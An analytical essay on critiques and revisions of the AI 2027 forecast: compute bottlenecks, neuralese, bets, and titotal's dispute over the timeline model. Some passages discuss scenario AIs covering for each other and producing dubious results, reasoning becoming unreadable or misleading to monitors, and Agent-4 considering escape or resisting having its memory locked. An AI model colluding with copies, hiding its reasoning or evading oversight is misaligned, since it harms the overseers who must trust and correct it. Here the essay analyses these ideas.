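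Readers argued about electricity. The scenario's compute forecast seems to assume that AI companies will buy up existing and planned capacity. One reader thought they could easily outbid other industries. Another replied that money alone doesn't produce transformers or substations, and that even a company with its own power plant needs permits, turbines and cooling. This looks like a good reason to expect delays before the intelligence explosion, but a weaker reason to expect a slow one, since the takeoff estimates assume that nobody adds chips for training once it starts.

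Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, worried that tariffs could raise the cost of a leading data centre, by his calculation by 15–17% or more. The AI Futures Project replied that the computation used to train the largest models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17% rise in cost cancels about six weeks of growth, so the reply seems right unless the tariffs cause a wider recession.

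Anton Leicht's argument is harder to dismiss. He expected AI progress to slow itself down as AI became important, because startups would turn into corporate service providers, customers would use up the chips, and the public would push back. The authors replied that most of the development in their story happens out of public view. They expected the intelligence explosion to take about a year, and thought private demonstrations would keep investors paying for that long. They pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a company valued at $30 billion that had never made a product. Private demonstrations may be enough for the final year, but Leicht argued that the investment needed to reach that point keeps growing, and that companies can justify it only by deploying AI successfully and fast.

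### One slow step

Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, called the scenario a bet against Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Even if *s* is infinite, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*). Newman calculated that AI 2027 assumes a speedup of about 250 times, so the work that AI can't accelerate would have to be less than 0.4% of the total. He thought it far more likely that at least one bottleneck would remain.

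The authors endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He asked readers to imagine a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster. Pure mathematics would surely speed up more than a thousandfold, because the copies could do everything human mathematicians do. The scenario's superhuman researchers can likewise, by definition, do every part of an AI researcher's job, so no slow human step remains. Greenblatt accepted that chips could still be a bottleneck, but he guessed that the best researcher at an AI company gets ten times as much out of them as a typical one. An AI that exceeded the best researcher by the same margin would get ten times as much as that researcher, and one that exceeded the best by twice that margin would get a hundred times as much.

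The reply addresses Newman's argument as he stated it, but only by assuming that the superhuman researcher exists, and its last step extrapolates well beyond any human. In the LessWrong comments on Zvi's post, a reader who had commented on an early draft raised a problem with developing such a researcher. The reader expected humans to still be better in June 2027 at tasks lasting a week or more, because feedback from such tasks comes slowly and experimenting on them takes a lot of compute. The reader also expected copies of Agent-4 to produce dubious results and cover for each other, so people would have to spend much of their time looking for groups of copies that had gone astray. If that is right, the last human jobs in AI research would be unusually hard to automate.

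### Neuralese and the price of readable thoughts

One critic quoted in Zvi's post said neuralese sounded plausible but was "totally fictional". In reply, a reader pointed to Chain of Continuous Thought, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues, mostly at Meta, published in December 2024. As with Agent-3, the model's internal vectors are fed back into it instead of being turned into words. Hao and colleagues first trained a small model, GPT-2, on solutions written out in full, then gradually replaced the written steps with vectors. The model solved 97% of logic puzzles that require planning ahead, compared with 78% when it reasoned in words. On school mathematics, it got 34% right, compared with 43% when it reasoned in words.

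Neuralese already existed before AI 2027, but the authors had to guess whether it would be worth using in large models. It might not be, because it slows training. When a model trains on ordinary text, every word of a passage is already known, so the computer can work on all the positions at once. With neuralese, each vector is unknown until the model has finished the previous step, so training has to go one step at a time. AI 2027 assumes that by April 2027 researchers have made this training more efficient and neuralese more useful.

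*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists six arguments that developers will switch to neuralese and seven that they won't. Written words lose a lot of information, and an active field of research is working on alternatives. But reasoning in ordinary language may already work well enough that moving away from it takes a great deal of training, and companies benefit commercially from being able to read their models' reasoning. AI 2027's fallback, if neuralese never arrives, is that models might learn an artificial language that people can't follow, or developers might train the English reasoning to look nice, which would make it misleading. The loss of readable reasoning in the story is therefore more plausible than the particular mechanism.

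Zvi also asks about the opposite choice. If developers insisted on plain text, with all the logic in words a human could follow, wouldn't that use much more compute? He calls this perhaps "the key question in the whole scenario". The requirement is stricter than it may sound, since a model can write fluent English while doing some of its real reasoning elsewhere.

The slowdown ending depends on how much readable reasoning slows AI research. Suppose OpenBrain is two months ahead of a rival when it switches to readable AIs, and its research multiplier falls from 70 to 20, as in the scenario. A rival that continued at 70 would catch up in 2.8 months. In the scenario, China has too few chips to keep up that pace, and OpenBrain also gets its American competitors' chips. Even with those advantages, the safer company would fall behind if the penalty for readable reasoning were much larger. The scenario's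 figures imply that safe AI is three and a half times slower, which is assumed rather than drawn from any experiment.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose views Zvi also covered, found a different weakness in the same ending. Agent-4 knows how researchers detect misalignment and helps with security, so it ought to realise that it has been caught, yet it lets them lock its shared memory without a fight. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out, and that an earlier escape attempt would have been very risky. He added that anyone who thinks Agent-4 could talk its way out should see this as an objection to the slowdown ending, since that is roughly what happens in the race ending. His answer keeps the overall scenario intact but makes the good outcome seem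 to depend even more on luck.

### How to score the scenario, and the bets

Zvi expected a lot of disagreement about how accurate the scenario had been, unless it turned out to be completely off base. A reader predicted that if it was not completely off base, there wouldn't be much disagreement by 2028. The reader is probably right if superintelligence exists by then. But the events could also happen in the predicted order two years late, or the scenario's details about 2026 could prove accurate without an intelligence explosion following. People would then have to decide how much the dates matter compared with the sequence, and how much credit to give the scenario for predicting trends that others also expected.

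The authors ran into a similar problem when they invited sceptics to bet. Most of the offers were about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, and they could make only a limited number of bets on that question. They wanted conditional bets about what would happen if there was one. Some of the scenario's predictions are easy to check separately, such as its prediction that only 4% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 polling. When critics called that too low, the AI Futures Project answered that climate change had got just 1% the month before.

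By the time of that reply, the project had confirmed two bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Taking the other side makes sense only if the milestone has at least a 50% chance of being reached by then. Lifland's published median was 2030, so by his own figures the bet favored Basch, though Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was 2028, could reasonably think it favored the project.

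Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than "What 2026 Looks Like", Kokotajlo's 2021 post. If AI 2027 is at least as accurate as of April 2028, Kulveit pays its authors $800. Otherwise, they pay him $100. He breaks even on average if his chance of winning is 8/9, so he should take the bet only if he is more than about 89% confident.

The project's write-up called the odds "criminal" and said it was basically giving money away to Kulveit. The remark is a joke, but it makes sense only if its writer put the chance of winning below 11%. Such a low estimate is a little less damning than it sounds, because the 2021 post did unusually well and is hard to match. Money may also be worth less to the winners if the scenario comes true. If they valued the $800 at half its present worth, they would need a 20% chance to break even.

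The judges will be some subset of Zvi, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the three best AIs available at the time. Zvi is hardly a detached judge, since he had praised both forecasts and recommended funding for the project, but both sides accepted him. The published terms don't specify how the judges should weigh a wrong date against a correct sequence of events, which could easily affect the result.

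Peter Johnson, another April critic, criticized the timeline model. He said its superexponential growth was so strong that even starting from "a sloth with an abacus" would give AGI within a few years. The authors admitted that they had implemented this part in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should have made its influence clearer. They defended superexponential growth as a real possibility that fitted recent trends, and said they had relied more on their other model. The physicist who writes as titotal examined both models in much more detail that June.

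## The June 2025 dispute over the timeline model, and the forecasts since

The model that titotal criticised forecasts when the first superhuman coder will arrive. The intelligence explosion in AI 2027 starts at that point, so a later arrival would delay the rest of the scenario. titotal let Lifland check the critique for factual errors before posting it. Zvi replied in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, where he thanked titotal, accepted several of the criticisms, and disputed their implications.

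### How the model worked

The model had two methods. The time-horizon method started from METR's measurements, which in early 2025 showed the best AIs completing 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. Each forecaster guessed the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, and the code extended the trend until it reached that length. Lifland guessed 10 years and Jurkovic 1.5 months. The code ran many times, drawing most of its inputs at random from a range, and produced a spread of dates.

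The authors preferred the benchmarks-and-gaps method, which started later, when AIs would match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. It then added the time needed to extend the AIs' time horizon to well-specified projects of about half a month, and the forecasters' guesses of how long it would take to close the remaining gaps, such as more complex engineering. By titotal's count, the median guesses were about 18 months for the horizon step and 24.5 months for the gaps.

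Growth was superexponential for two reasons. AI help with research sped up progress in every run, including those labelled "exponential". In about 40% of runs, the code also made each doubling of the horizon take 10% less time than the one before, on the assumption that longer tasks become easier to extend. The idea is that an AI may need fewer new skills to go from one year of reliable work to two than from one hour to two.

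A simplified example, which leaves out AI help with research, shows how much this matters. Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / (1 − 0.9) months.

Reaching a time horizon of one work-month (167 hours) takes 9.4 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, that takes about 28 months, compared with 42 if every doubling took 4.5 months. Under the same assumption, any number of doublings would fit within 45 months (4.5/0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

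The curve also makes the forecasters' disagreement about the required time horizon matter less. In the example, AIs reach Jurkovic's 1.5-month threshold after 29 months and Lifland's 10-year threshold after 37, a gap of 8 months. With a constant doubling time, they would take 45 and 73 months, a gap of 28.

### The criticisms and the answers

titotal objected that the model left out uncertainty where it mattered most. Every run started at exactly 15 minutes, although METR's chart has wide error bars, and every superexponential run used exactly 10%. Using 5% in the example would delay the one-month horizon from 28 months to 34, and using 15% would bring it forward to 23. Zvi agreed that all of these inputs should be uncertain, and thought most AI forecasts had the same fault. He added that more uncertainty makes faster progress more likely as well as slower progress. One of his readers replied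 that a superhuman coder could hardly arrive much before 2027 but could easily arrive much later. Lifland's next version of the model let the 10% vary.

A Reddit user had found a stranger problem by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035. In the example, the change requires 36 extra doublings but adds only 16 months, because the horizon still has to become infinite by month 45. Zvi accepted that something was wrong, but pointed out that AI can't speed up its own development until it can do tasks lasting at least a few minutes, so nobody should start the curve earlier. This is a fair defence of using the model from 2025 onwards, but it means that the older data can't support the curve and the case for it has to rest on arguments about future AIs.

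titotal thought those arguments were weak. An amateur can get through a week's job by following tutorials, but a year's job takes someone with years of experience, and AIs have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Zvi replied that people who can keep up an effort for a year have solved most of the problems of keeping it up for ten. What mainly stops them is ageing and the rest of life, which AIs don't have to deal with. That seems plausible for persistence but less so for expertise, and neither of them had measurements.

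Zvi sided with titotal on another of the arguments. AI 2027 had cited the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it as a sign of superexponential growth. But shorter delays make releases bunch together, so progress looks faster than it is. Lifland removed the argument. He still thought superexponential growth was plausible, and had given it a 45% probability in the original model. Without such growth, he said, the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much lower, though still above 10%.

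His updated model gave a roughly 90% chance that such growth would begin eventually, though often only at long horizons. titotal saw no justification for the delayed start. Zvi noted that in much of that 90%, the growth began at horizons too long to affect the forecast dates much.

The part of the model covering AI help with research had a clearer error. When titotal ran the equation backwards, it implied that algorithmic progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made it 3–30% faster. AI 2027 set the current speed to about 1.1 to reflect that estimate, but the equation then made the speed in 2022 less than 1. titotal calculated that if the equation were made to fit both years, a superhuman coder would speed up research by only 17%.

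Zvi called the objection "technically correct" and said the model needed reworking. He thought the future speedup could still be large, because an AI agent may be nearly useless until it passes some threshold and then quickly become very useful. But he said people should be more sceptical about how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. Lifland's updated version used a more complicated calculation of the speedup, with separate terms for labour and accumulated research, which helped push its dates later.

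The RE-Bench complaint was about presentation as much as mathematics. The forecasters had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assuming a ceiling of 2.0, and found that AIs would probably match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal discovered that the code never used this result and instead used each forecaster's own range, which ran from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

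Zvi defended using a calculation to inform a judgement rather than replace it, though he thought the authors should have made this clear and that Jurkovic's dates were unreasonably early. Lifland also defended adjusting by judgement. He promised to correct the website and agreed that dropping RE-Bench from the model might be better.

Zvi was more worried than titotal that the two forecasters' thresholds for the time-horizon method differed by a factor of 80, while both guessed the same half-month horizon for the benchmarks-and-gaps method. He wanted to know how both could be right. He basically agreed that the gaps were guesses about technology that didn't exist yet, and said he would probably leave them out of the final calculation.

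titotal also showed how little the data could settle. METR had measured only 11 models at the time. Two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted those measurements almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Zvi answered that this was "kind of the point", since forecasters have to use other evidence as well, and that if anything the authors had understated the uncertainty. He is right that a forecast can use more than the data. The choice between the curves then depends on judgement, though, and the simulation adds little to it.

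Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They first wrote in their reply that the critique would not significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that it plausibly might.

### The word "bad", and peer review

Zvi disliked how the critique was presented, starting with the word "bad" in its title. He thought titotal's strong disagreement would have been clear without it. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended the word. He argued that titotal had already discussed the details with the authors in private and was now telling a wider public, many of whom would read only the title, that a prestigious model didn't deserve its prestige. Zvi replied that the title was well chosen if the aim was to lower the project's status, but that he would have hoped for a different aim.

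This leaves Zvi open to a charge of double standards. In April he had called broad scepticism about faster research "bizarre" and one of Patel's arguments "intelligence denialism". In the June post he listed titotal's earlier headlines as a hint of bias, while denying that he was accusing anyone of having an axe to grind. titotal at least supported the word "bad" with a long argument, and the AI 2027 team accepted parts of it.

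The economist Tyler Cowen shared the critique as vindication of his view that warnings about AI doom need formal modelling and traditional peer review. Zvi called this absurd. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote, since a physicist had gone through the code in public and the authors were fixing the mistakes. A reader replied that peer review should come before publication, because most of the people who will ever read AI 2027 had read it before it was corrected. The reader added that journals also enforce useful habits, such as keeping track of versions.

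Both had a point. The public review was probably more thorough than a journal's would have been, but titotal had planned to ignore the scenario before a video about it reached millions of views. Lifland also had to apologise for updating the forecast on the website without announcing it.

### How much the critique changed

Zvi concluded that none of the criticisms challenged the fundamental findings, "only the price", by which he meant the dates. He still thought AI would increasingly speed up AI research and that this could lead to superintelligence, but he guessed it would happen more slowly than the authors thought. He found 2027 "totally plausible" for a superhuman coder, though his own median was substantially later.

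titotal's deeper objection was to people making life decisions on the strength of a shoddy model. A physicist wants a model to have strong theoretical reasons behind it or a record of matching data, and titotal thought this one had neither. titotal recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and offered no alternative forecast. Zvi replied that people have to decide anyway, and that a rough probability with its reasons is more useful than none. Lifland similarly defended his model as the "least bad" one available.

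Zvi's argument is a good reason to publish a forecast, but how far people should rely on the forecast depends on what they would use it for. A rough probability is enough to decide whether to take 2027 seriously, but someone deciding whether to give up a career or a pension needs to know how much weight the later dates deserve, and that is where the model was weakest.

### The record of 2025, and the revisions

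In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They got 65% by combining categories of prediction; the mean over individual predictions was 75%.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the scenario's prediction of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. The speedup of AI research was also smaller than predicted, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large it had been at the start.

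The grading of time horizons revived one of titotal's complaints, about a graph the authors had been sharing that showed AI 2027's supposed trajectory but did not come from the model. Progress on METR's 80% horizon was at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times the pace of the graph. Anyone who judged the scenario by the graph would have thought it was well behind, even though it was on track according to the model.

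Lifland's June 2025 update put the superhuman coder a year or two later than the original model did. A new model at the end of 2025 led several newspapers to report a big delay. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that the newspapers had compared the old most likely year with the new medians. The new model also changed the milestone to an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The authors' medians for this milestone then moved earlier.

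| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo now thought horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one.

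By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were relying less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they admitted that the method had "huge weaknesses". They said that nobody knew what time horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder, and that different views on superexponential growth led to vastly different dates. titotal had made much the same criticism of the curve 14 months earlier.

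Their favourite replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that it was 2 and would need to reach 20. He assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every 5 months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. This measure has a clearer endpoint, but its current value is still unclear. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, while a METR study had measured 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its own figure was too low because keen users of AI were less likely to take part. The August post also raised the authors' estimate of progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

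### November 2026

The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

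In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster, which would put reality five months ahead of AI 2027 on that measure. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace a company's whole human research staff, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

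Their methods for dating that milestone gave medians from February 2027 to mid-2028. The authors said they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, but doubted any would change the conclusion. It is a large change to base mainly on one estimate at one company, especially since the public can't see most of the evidence.

Zvi was less surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AIs building better AIs), he agreed that the speedup was several months ahead of AI 2027. He said he had already made the major updates to his views, because the companies had been describing the same thing in public.

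Nine days later, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and he warned against plans that would fail if it took longer. His forecast was still later than the authors', as in June 2025, but by much less.

METR's next measurements support fast progress but don't clearly support a 2027 date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that public models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks to its test, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing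 exponentially. METR's original chart had shown the time horizon doubling every four months. That chart usually shows horizons at 50% success, whereas the AI 2027 model used 80%, which gives much shorter horizons.

Steady growth at that rate would not be enough for the scenario. If the 80% horizon also doubled every four months, it would go from 15 minutes in early 2025 to about 16 hours in early 2027, when the AIs in the scenario can do tasks that take people several years. A superhuman researcher could still arrive in 2027 if it needs a horizon much shorter than several years, or if AI help with research makes the horizon grow faster.

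The exact horizons are less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different treatments of the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size equals only about five months of progress.

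In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) raised the larger problem that, at 80% success, the horizons in AI 2027 were 111 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 114 times as long as Google's. Real research is messier than a benchmark, which Lifland had partly allowed for in 2025 by requiring a 10-year horizon. But the gap is a serious difficulty for anyone who, like Jurkovic, expected a horizon of a month or two to be enough.

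According to Newsroom America, METR also tested judgement directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. One of the authors' November methods extrapolates research taste in a straight line, which gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Designing a useful evaluation is much closer to research taste than fixing code is, so METR's result is a reason to doubt that taste is improving as fast as the method assumes.
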